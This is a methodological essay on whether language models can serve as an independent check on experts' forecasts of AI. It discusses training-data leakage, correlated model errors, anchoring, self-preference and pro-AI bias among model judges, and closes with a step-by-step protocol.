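Kousha and colleagues acknowledge that the statements and the expert scores were both online. They think it unlikely that the model had connected the two, because the scores were mostly in spreadsheets and charts. But it might have learned from press releases in which universities advertised their top marks, or it might have relied on universities' reputations, which wouldn't require having seen any scores. Earlier research suggested that reputation had influenced the human assessors in a previous exercise, so the experts and the model could agree because both are biased towards famous universities.

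One result, from clinical medicine, is evidence that the model was not simply recalling the official scores. The model gave the top score to 23 of 31 departments, while the experts gave it to four, and the two rankings were not significantly related. If the model had memorized the official scores, it should have matched them more closely.

### Sixteen models and one survey

The best-known attempt to compare models with experts on the future of AI shows how such comparisons go wrong. In July 2024, Davide, Torre and colleagues asked 16 leading models for the probability of AGI by late 2030 (*AI Predicts AGI*, 2024). The answers listed in the paper range from 3% to 47.6%, with a median of 12.25%, though the abstract gives 12.5%. Davide and colleagues describe this result as closely aligned with the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which AI researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027.

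The two figures are for dates three years apart. The survey's combined forecast was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and a straight line between those points gives about 16% by 2030. Davide and colleagues write that they adjusted the experts' figure for the later date when they scored how close each model came to it. But models that answered 8% and 12.5% got the same score, which implies that the target was still only about 10.25%.

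The events were different too. The survey question was about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The models estimated the chance that an AI would do at least one of three things: win a journalism prize under a human pen name, discover a new cancer treatment with researchers who don't know they are working with an AI, or run a multinational company for a year with record profits. Winning the prize alone would have counted as AGI, and that is surely easier than doing every job in the economy. If a model gives the easier event about the same probability as the experts gave the harder one, even with three extra years allowed, its forecast implies slower progress than theirs.

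The survey's results had been online since January 2024, so they may have been in the training text of the newest models, and results from its earlier rounds very probably were. The researchers also encouraged the models to rely on published opinion by instructing them to examine other forecasts. Seven of the 16 did so, citing for example the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of AGI by 2029. The instructions included a base rate of 1%, and most of the models described calculations that started from it. Some of what looks like the models' own judgement therefore came from the researchers.

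Still, the models probably weren't all reciting the survey, because their answers would then have clustered near its figure, and none of the 16 answered between 8% and 12%. The match between the medians may be partly luck. Davide and colleagues concede in the body of the paper, but not in the abstract, that comparing the models' performance with the experts' would not be appropriate because the instructions differed, and that agreement with the experts doesn't guarantee accuracy.

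The next step of the study was circular by design. Each model graded all 16 forecasts, including its own, on nine criteria, one of which rewarded citing other forecasts. The models gave the highest grades to the forecast of 47.6%, which was the furthest from the survey. Davide and colleagues compared the models' ranking with an "expert ranking", which they had calculated from each forecast's distance to the survey figure rather than by asking experts to rank the forecasts.

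Sixteen forecasts make 120 pairs to put in order. When Davide and colleagues weighted the graders' votes by a popular measure of model quality, the graders' ranking disagreed with the experts' on 67 pairs, slightly more than a random order would on average. They then searched for weights that would bring the two rankings closer, which cut the disagreements to 43. In another version, they first removed GPT-4o and pplx-70b-online as outliers because these models' forecasts were so far from the experts'. They present the resulting weights as new "AGI benchmarks". Because they chose the weights for their agreement with the experts, that agreement cannot validate either ranking. To test the weights, they would have needed other questions whose answers played no part in choosing the weights.

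### Mistakes that models share

Asking models from several companies does little to reduce the problem if they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even between companies. The paper also tested models on marking one another's answers. A model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. A model that checks a scenario will likewise tend to miss the errors it shares with the experts who wrote it.

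Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how similar the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were. Each model gave a probability for each of 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that already had answers. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably memorised.

The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how similar the models' judgement is. Each error is the model's probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors, even if they have nothing else in common. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reported for human crowds, but a fair comparison would need individual human forecasts on the same 568 questions.

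Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

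*SynthAVE* offers a third measurement, from a very different task. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and instructions to judge product labels for online shops. The formula for the effective number of experts turns each correlation into a number of independent judges:

| | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro, forecasts | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
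| Kohli, reading task | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

These numbers measure how independent the models are of one another, but not how independent they are of the experts, which matters more for a check. Nine models could make quite different mistakes in reading and still have learned the same view of AI risk from the same few essays.

### Choosing models that differ

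The obvious remedy is to use models from different families (groups of related models from one developer), but the evidence on how much this helps is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within the same family and 0.34 across families. But Kohli found a difference of only about 0.05, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each company lowered the effective number from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best models failed on the same hard items. Asking the models to reason step by step also made their errors more alike.

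An analyst should therefore measure how much models differ instead of inferring it from which companies made them. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, did this with five models on 113 Metaculus questions, looking for the best combination of five forecasts. The best combination had two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok was only third in accuracy on its own, but excluding it lowered the combined score by about 1.7 points on a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. The sample is small and the differences have no confidence intervals, so the order of the models is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

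Analysts can also give each model different evidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work in which each model received its own part of the evidence. These models herded less and revised their answers more substantially than models that all saw the same material. But splitting the evidence can't remove what the models learned in training, which may be most of what they have to go on for a question such as the chance of AGI by 2035.

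### Knowledge cutoffs

A model can't have learned from a study published after its training text ended. To compare simulated panels with human ones, Lorenz and Fritz therefore looked for studies that came out after the knowledge cutoffs of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 and included each expert's answers, preferably with reasons. Only two cybersecurity studies met all three conditions.

An AI model whose training data ends before a document was published may still have learned the opinions in it. Experts who took part in a workshop in 2025 probably held similar views in 2023, and some had published them. In a long-running argument such as the one over AI catastrophe, hardly any position is new enough for a training cutoff to exclude.

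A model's stated training cutoff can also be misleading. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as monthly inflation and share prices. Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy fell to chance on facts dated after mid-2021. An error in this direction is safe for an analyst who wants a model that hasn't seen the answers, but it is a problem for one who assumes the model knows about recent events.

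That assumption matters for AI, where a model too old to have learned from the experts is also too old to have information on what current systems can do. The analyst can put recent test results into the question and leave out all forecasts, but then has to decide which results matter. Letting the model search the web instead defeats the purpose of using an older model, even if the search is limited to older pages, because later information can get past date limits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives examples, including a search that returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College that was relevant only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

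### Tests for memorised answers

The simplest test, asking the model whether it already knows the answer, didn't work when Qian and colleagues tried it. After they excluded cases where repeating the previous month's value would do, GPT-5 answered 76% of the facts correctly, but when asked whether it knew them, it answered "yes" for only 38%. It was right on 61% of the facts for which it answered "no", when guessing would have given about 27%. An analyst who asks a model whether it has seen a survey should therefore not rely on a "no".

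Telling the model to answer as if it were an earlier date doesn't work either. When Qian and colleagues did this, the share of cases in which GPT-5 reported knowing the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. The instruction made the model report its knowledge less often but didn't remove it. The reason, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), is that models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge comes from after a given date.

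Another common test for leakage, meaning that a model has memorised the answers, can fail models that have memorised nothing. It compares a model's forecasting scores on questions settled before its training cutoff with its scores on questions settled afterwards, and treats better scores on the older questions as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied this kind of test to five leading models, using only questions settled after their cutoffs. Four of the five failed, although none could have memorised an outcome. A model knows more about events close to its cutoff than about later ones, so its scores decline with time even without leakage.

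Zhang and Stadie propose better tests. If a model hasn't memorised the answers, its accuracy should decline gradually as the questions get more recent, so a sudden drop exactly at the cutoff suggests memorisation. Researchers can also compare the model with a similar one whose cutoff came before all the questions, and check whether the suspect model has a larger advantage on the older questions. Rewording the questions many times can reveal partial memory, but not how much it improved the score. Zhang and Stadie used these methods on five models that the simpler comparison would have flagged and found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested, though they could have missed small effects.

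Even a faint memory of an outcome can improve a model's score substantially. Suppose a model would forecast 40% with no memory of the outcome, but the event happened and a faint memory of it moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 70%. The Brier penalty then falls by three quarters, from 0.36 to 0.09.

All these tests look for remembered outcomes, but a scenario for 2035 has no outcome yet. A model can still remember what experts said about it. To test for this, an analyst could adapt the comparison of two models by putting an expert survey's questions to two similar models, one with training text that ends before the survey was published and one with text that ends afterwards. If the newer model's estimates are closer to the experts', it may have learned from the survey, or it may have learned about the same new AI systems that influenced the experts. To help tell which, the analyst could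 ask both models related questions that weren't in the survey. If their answers to those differ just as much, the newer model's estimates more likely changed because of news about AI systems.

Withholding names takes less work, but in the tests by Lorenz and Fritz it kept the models from using legitimate knowledge of how capable each AI system was. A famous scenario is also recognisable without its title. A model trained on many discussions of *AI 2027* will probably recognise the story from its plot, just as ChatGPT could have identified most of the universities from their statements.

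The analyst can test whether the model is repeating a published estimate by changing the scenario so that none fits it, for example by moving the date or halving the supply of chips. If the model is repeating a figure, its estimate may not change. But a model that has learned the experts' reasoning will apply it to the new scenario and give a plausible answer, so the test will miss its dependence on the experts.

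### Human experts also read one another

A strong reply from defenders of AI checks is that human experts aren't independent either. They read the same papers, attend the same conferences and know one another's estimates, yet nobody concludes that a second expert's opinion is worthless. In the earlier example, a second expert who repeats the first expert 30% of the time raises confidence to 78% instead of 84%, which is still worth having. On this view, an AI check needs to be only as independent as the human reviewer it would replace.

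The reply is right that independence is a matter of degree, and some of the evidence that people are more independent than models is weaker than it looks. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the reading tasks, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But the answer key was the majority view of people like them, so a mistake that most people make counts as the correct answer. The people were also labelling sentences, and had no reason to read one another's work beforehand. A panel of AI experts who have argued about the same scenarios for years may be worth fewer independent judges.

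Spiro argues that models inherited their errors from people. On technology questions settled before ChatGPT came out, human forecasters on Metaculus overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 percentage points on average, and so did the models on technology questions overall. Across five subjects, the correlation between human and model biases was 0.87. We would expect this pattern if models had learned from human writing, but the correlation rests on only five data points, and the two biases were partly measured against the same outcomes. For questions settled after ChatGPT came out, the correlation was −0.28, which could easily be due to chance.

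Human reviewers have two practical advantages over a model. First, an organiser can ask them what they have read and choose someone from outside the group that wrote the scenario, whereas companies rarely disclose what a model has learned from. Second, some reviewers have evidence that was never published or written down, such as experience of running a power grid or defending a company's network. A model can't contribute that evidence, though it can apply public knowledge more widely than any human reviewer.

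To find out whether a human reviewer or the model is the better check on the experts, an organiser can ask the original experts, the reviewer and the model the same short-term questions, chosen so that none of them could have seen the answers. Once the outcomes are known, the organiser can compare how often the reviewer and the model made the same mistakes as the experts. If the model shared fewer of those mistakes and was about as accurate as the reviewer, it is the better check on questions of that kind, even though it learned from the experts' writing.

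## When the AI model and the experts influence each other

Even a model that has learned nothing from the experts can lose its independence during the check. Suppose an expert gives a scenario a 10% chance and a model gives it 40%. If each is shown the other's figure and moves halfway towards it, both end up at 25%. They agree only because they have averaged their first answers, and their agreement hides a 30-point gap that somebody should have investigated.

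### Models that see a rating first

An analyst might give the model the experts' assessment and ask whether it is reasonable. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, rated 20 short texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Sometimes a model saw only the text and the scoring criteria, and sometimes it also read that the text was a revision with a prior score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark. With the extra lines, seven of the eight models gave lower ratings on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points, and the share of its ratings that reached the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the falls were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points.

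Lowering the rating may have been reasonable, since the models couldn't know that the score was random, and another judge's low opinion is normally some evidence about a text. But an analyst who wants a second opinion gets one that the first has already influenced.

The size of the prior score did not always matter. For one story, GPT-4.1's tendency to answer with a 4 instead of a 5 hardly changed whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, but for one summary, each extra point in the prior score raised the model's rating by about a quarter of a point. The study used only low scores, so it doesn't show whether a high one would raise ratings as much.

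A second experiment is closer to a scenario check because the model had to catch mistakes. An older model had put 222 samples from a company's message-screening system in the wrong category. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the wrong label, but only 11.3% when it did. The researchers also made up wrong labels for 219 other samples that the older model had labelled correctly. Seeing these labels lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 samples it had judged correctly without them.

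Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier result removed the average loss of accuracy on these labels. It did not reduce the effect on ratings in the one case that Kapetanovic and colleagues tried, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made that effect larger. It is therefore safer to withhold the earlier result from the model.

These models saw what looked like an earlier evaluation rather than an expert's opinion, so they might defer to experts more or less than they did here. Asking models how much they trust experts doesn't show how much they will defer. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) found that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but tended to choose the algorithm's predictions even when the humans had performed better. When forecasting, models can defer almost completely,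 as GPT-4.5 did when it copied the market prices it saw on ForecastBench. Seeing a human forecast doesn't always help them, either. When *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) added the current human forecast to each question, the models became no better at predicting how forecasts would change.

The model should first answer in a new session, with the scenario and the evidence but without the experts' figures. The analyst also has to remove phrases such as "this unlikely outcome", which reveal the experts' opinion without giving a number. Once the first answer is recorded, the model can read the experts' reasons and answer again.

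If the model's second answer is closer to the experts' estimate, the change may be due to their reasons or just to their number. To tell which, the analyst can give other copies of the model the same reasons with a false estimate, such as 60% instead of 30%. If those copies' answers move towards 60%, they are following the number.

### Experts who see the model first

The same problem arises in the other direction. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment that can measure it. Participants play city managers who make a forecast from a card of information, receive advice labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert, and then give a final forecast. With both forecasts on record, an organiser can calculate how far the advice moved each person:

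weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast)/(advice − first forecast)

An expert who moves from 10% to 25% after seeing a model's forecast of 40% has moved 15 of the 30 percentage points toward it, which is a weight of 0.5. Without a record of the first forecast, nobody could tell this expert from one who had thought 25% all along.

It can be sensible for experts to move towards the model's advice. Spiro cites a 2024 experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues in which language-model assistants made people's forecasts more accurate. An organiser who only wants the best forecast may therefore want experts to see the model's answer. An organiser who wants to check the experts and the model against each other has to collect first answers from both before the experts see the model's.

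Spiro also looked for signs that AI had influenced human forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By early 2023, the crowd's forecasts had moved towards the answers that language models later gave. Most of this movement was towards the truth. After allowing for that, the crowd had moved about 2% of the way towards the models' answers, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to 7%.

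This is weak evidence that forecasters resist AI advice. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and the second set of forecasts began two months after ChatGPT's launch. The forecasters also couldn't have consulted the models in the comparison, such as GPT-4o, because those models didn't exist yet.

The influence between AI models and experts can become impossible to measure, as a recent index shows. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) rates how prepared 31 jurisdictions are for the possibility that AI systems have feelings. Language models first scored each jurisdiction on six categories, such as policy and research. Reviewers, including members of an advisory board, then read the scores and the reasons for them, and revised the scores until they stopped changing. The United Kingdom came first, with 49 points out of 100.

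No reviewer scored a jurisdiction without seeing the models' scores, so the results don't show how far those scores influenced the reviewers. The influence matters because the models' scores were unstable. Across repeated runs, the Netherlands' total ranged from 30.4 to 50.3. Its published total of 32.35 puts it 19th, while 50.3 would have put it first. Reviewers who started from 50 might well have settled on a higher total. Rost says that the United States stayed in the same tier in every run, but its lowest total, 38.5, is below that tier's minimum of 40.

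The reviewers could have scored a random sample of the jurisdictions before seeing the models' figures. If these blind scores differed from the models' figures by 15 points on average, and scores given after seeing the figures differed by 3, most of the agreement would come from seeing the figures.

### Models that judge their own writing

When the same model writes and rates a scenario, it may give a high rating because it favours its own style. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) lists self-preference among the known biases of model judges, along with biases related to the order and length of answers. Using a different model as the judge helps, but may not be enough. According to Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, earlier research found that models tend to favour AI-written text in general.

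La Malfa and colleagues took the first precaution by having a Google model rate the workplace scenarios that an OpenAI model had written. The Google model still rated them more plausible than the workers did. It may rate AI-written text more highly in general, or the model and the workers may have used the rating scale differently.

Telling whether a model favours its own scenarios or writes better ones requires comparing its ratings with people's. Suppose model A rates its own scenarios 4.6 on average and model B's 4.1, while people who don't know which model wrote which rate them 4.3 and 4.1. People also prefer A's scenarios, by 0.2 points, so only 0.3 points of A's 0.5-point gap look like self-preference.

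If an AI judge reads criticism of a draft scenario and then rates the revised version higher, the text may have improved, or the criticism may have changed the judge's standards. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* separates these effects for models that see other models' opinions. An analyst can do much the same by having fresh copies of the judge rate both versions without seeing the criticism.

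### Models that judge AI

Using AI models to check AI scenarios raises an additional problem, because the models are assessing their own technology. Trabelsi and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for a bias in favour of AI. They first asked the models for the five best options in investment, study, careers and start-up companies, without mentioning AI. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. Nobody knows how often it should appear, so this result alone doesn't establish a bias.

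The other two experiments had correct answers to check the models' estimates against. In one, the models estimated salaries listed in official American records, with the AI jobs matched to other jobs by occupation, state, industry and pay level. They overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% and the others by 3.5%. Replacing an ordinary job title with the matched AI title, with every other detail unchanged, raised the estimates by 10.2%, while the real difference in pay was 2.7%. In the other, the models overestimated how many degrees and certificates AI programmes awarded, by about 28% more than for similar computing programmes. All 11 models erred in AI's favour in both experiments.

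The models answered with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and longer reasoning might have corrected some of the errors. None of the experiments asked for a forecast of AI progress. If the bias extends to such forecasts, models would predict faster progress, which in recent years would often have made their forecasts more accurate by accident. The bias could also lead a model to overestimate AI's benefits or the harm it could do.

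Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several causes, including enthusiastic training text and instructions that tell the model it is an AI assistant, but they didn't test any of them. A developer might also train a model to discuss AI's dangers in a reassuring or a cautious way, which could push its risk estimates down or up. A researcher with access to the model from before that training could check for this by asking both versions the same questions.

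An analyst without such access can adapt the job-title experiment by giving the model several years of growth figures for a technology and asking for the next year's figure. The analyst calls the technology AI in half of the questions and something else in the rest. Some difference between the two sets of answers may be justified, because AI may grow differently from other technologies, so the analyst should use past cases and compare the answers with what happened.

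### Forecasts that models write

Language models also write some of the literature that later experts and models will read. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the text of the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues. The lead researcher supplied outlines and the main ideas, the models wrote drafts, and the human authors checked and corrected the drafts over dozens of exchanges.

The authors found citations with the wrong year, misattributed quotations and references to papers that didn't exist. Some drafts contained outdated facts or stated a source's claims more confidently than the source did. Before publication, each of the four authors checked every reference. They noticed no pattern of errors that pushed the analysis in one direction, but they don't say how many errors they found. They also acknowledge that the models might share blind spots. Checking references won't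 reveal an important argument that all three models left out.

A future model may learn from this report as if it were only the view of four RAND researchers, although earlier models generated many of the words. If the future model's answers then match the report, the match may partly reflect the earlier models' output.

Model-written scenarios can also look like data about the world. La Malfa and colleagues built a classification of workplace risks from 8,589 scenarios. GPT-4o-mini wrote 8,356 (97%) of them, and the rest came from real incidents and documented failures. Mistaken actions by AI agents make up 30.6% of the scenarios. This figure reflects how often GPT-4o-mini wrote about such mistakes, but a later reader could easily take it for a measure of how often they happen.

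Both papers disclose how they used models, so a careful reader can take that into account. Authors can also mark which passages a model drafted and publish the experts' own dated estimates separately. An analyst counting sources for a claim should then trace each one to a person's judgement or a measurement.

### Forecasts that change events

A published forecast can also affect whether the event happens, as Moore's did in the chip industry. Sarma and colleagues point out that pessimistic forecasts may slow AI development by reducing investment, and optimistic ones may speed it up.

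In an invented example, a company's chance of building a certain AI system by 2030 depends on how much money investors provide, and they follow the published forecast:

chance of success = 20% + 0.5 × published forecast

If forecasters publish 20%, the chance rises to 30% and their forecast is too low. If they then publish 30%, the chance rises to 35%. Only a forecast of 40% remains correct after publication, because 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 40%.

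A warning can make the event it predicts less likely. Suppose the chance of a major cyberattack is 30% if nobody prepares, but publishing that figure leads companies to improve their defences and the chance falls to 15%. If no attack comes, people may say the forecasters exaggerated, although 30% was the right estimate for a world without the warning.

AI checks are harder to score when a forecast affects the outcome. If a company plans around the experts' date and meets it, the experts get a good score, and so does a model that only repeated their date. Forecasts from both experts and models should therefore include assumptions about how people will respond to them. Conditional questions, which Sarma and colleagues recommend for policy, are useful here too.

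### Planted errors

An organiser can test whether a reviewer notices mistakes by adding some on purpose. For *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, SaferAI falsified three of 12 estimates, and the only expert reviewer challenged all three. His clearest challenge was to a 25% chance that attackers who had broken into a network could collect the victim's files, which SaferAI had lowered from 90%. He replied that this step wouldn't be much of an obstacle.

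Three planted errors are too few to show that a reviewer is reliable. A reviewer who catches only 37% of errors would still catch all three about 5% of the time. With 30 planted errors, even a reviewer who catches 90% would catch all of them only about 4% of the time, so catching all 30 would be much stronger evidence.

The organiser also needs to count false alarms. A reviewer who objected to all 12 estimates would have caught the three false ones too. The published comments cover only those three, so they don't show how many of the nine genuine estimates the expert disputed. Suppose a model catches 80% of wrong estimates and objects to 10% of sound ones. If 10 estimates in 100 are wrong, it will object to 8 of the wrong ones and 9 of the sound ones, so only 8 of its 17 objections will be justified.

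Planted errors have a more basic limitation as a test of an AI check, because they usually depart from what the experts believe. A model that has learned the experts' views will notice them but may overlook mistakes the experts made themselves. The organiser should therefore include some real expert estimates that turned out to be wrong, on questions settled after the model's knowledge cutoff.

### A protocol for the check

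These safeguards have to come in a certain order, because nobody can recover a blind answer afterwards.

1. Before anyone answers, write down the questions, what would settle them, the evidence that everyone will receive and the results that would count against the experts.
2. Ask each expert for a private estimate with reasons, before they see any model's answer. Ask what response to the forecast they assume, and store the answers with the date.
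3. Choose at least two models from different developers, neither of which helped to write the scenario. Test them on similar questions with known answers, on planted errors and on past mistakes by experts. Test them for a bias about AI as well.
4. Give each model the scenario and the evidence in a new session, without the experts' figures. Ask several times, in different words, for the chance that the scenario happens and the chance that it doesn't.
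5. Compare the first answers. List every contradiction, factual error, missing piece of evidence and large gap between the estimates.
6. Let the experts and the models read each other's reasons and answer again. Give some copies of each model a false expert estimate to measure deference.
7. Ask people who took no part in the first six steps to judge the remaining disputes.
8. Publish the first and final answers, the unresolved disputes and a note of which passages a model drafted.

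Once a reader has confirmed a contradiction, a factual error, or an overlooked source that would change an estimate, it counts against the expert assessment, regardless of the model's track record.

A gap between two numbers is harder to interpret, because either number may be wrong. If the experts' typical error on similar quantities is *e*₁, the model's is *e*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the typical gap between them is:

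√(*e*₁² + *e*₂² − 2*r* × *e*₁ × *e*₂)

If the two estimates have typical errors of 8 and 6 percentage points, and those errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gap between the estimates will typically be about 7 points. The organiser could decide in advance that a gap of more than twice that, or about 14 points, counts against the experts' estimate if it appears with both models and every wording of the question. The experts should first have a chance to point to evidence the models lacked. If they can't, they should withdraw their single figure and publish a range that includes the models' answers, though the models could still be the ones that are wrong.

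Nobody can measure the experts' error or the model's error for the probability of a scenario in 2035. If both errors could plausibly be 30 points, with the same correlation, the typical gap between the two estimates is also 30 points and the threshold is 60. An expert estimate of 30% would then pass the check for any model estimate up to 90%. Because the expert estimate could hardly have failed, passing the check doesn't validate it, even if the model's estimate is also exactly 30%.
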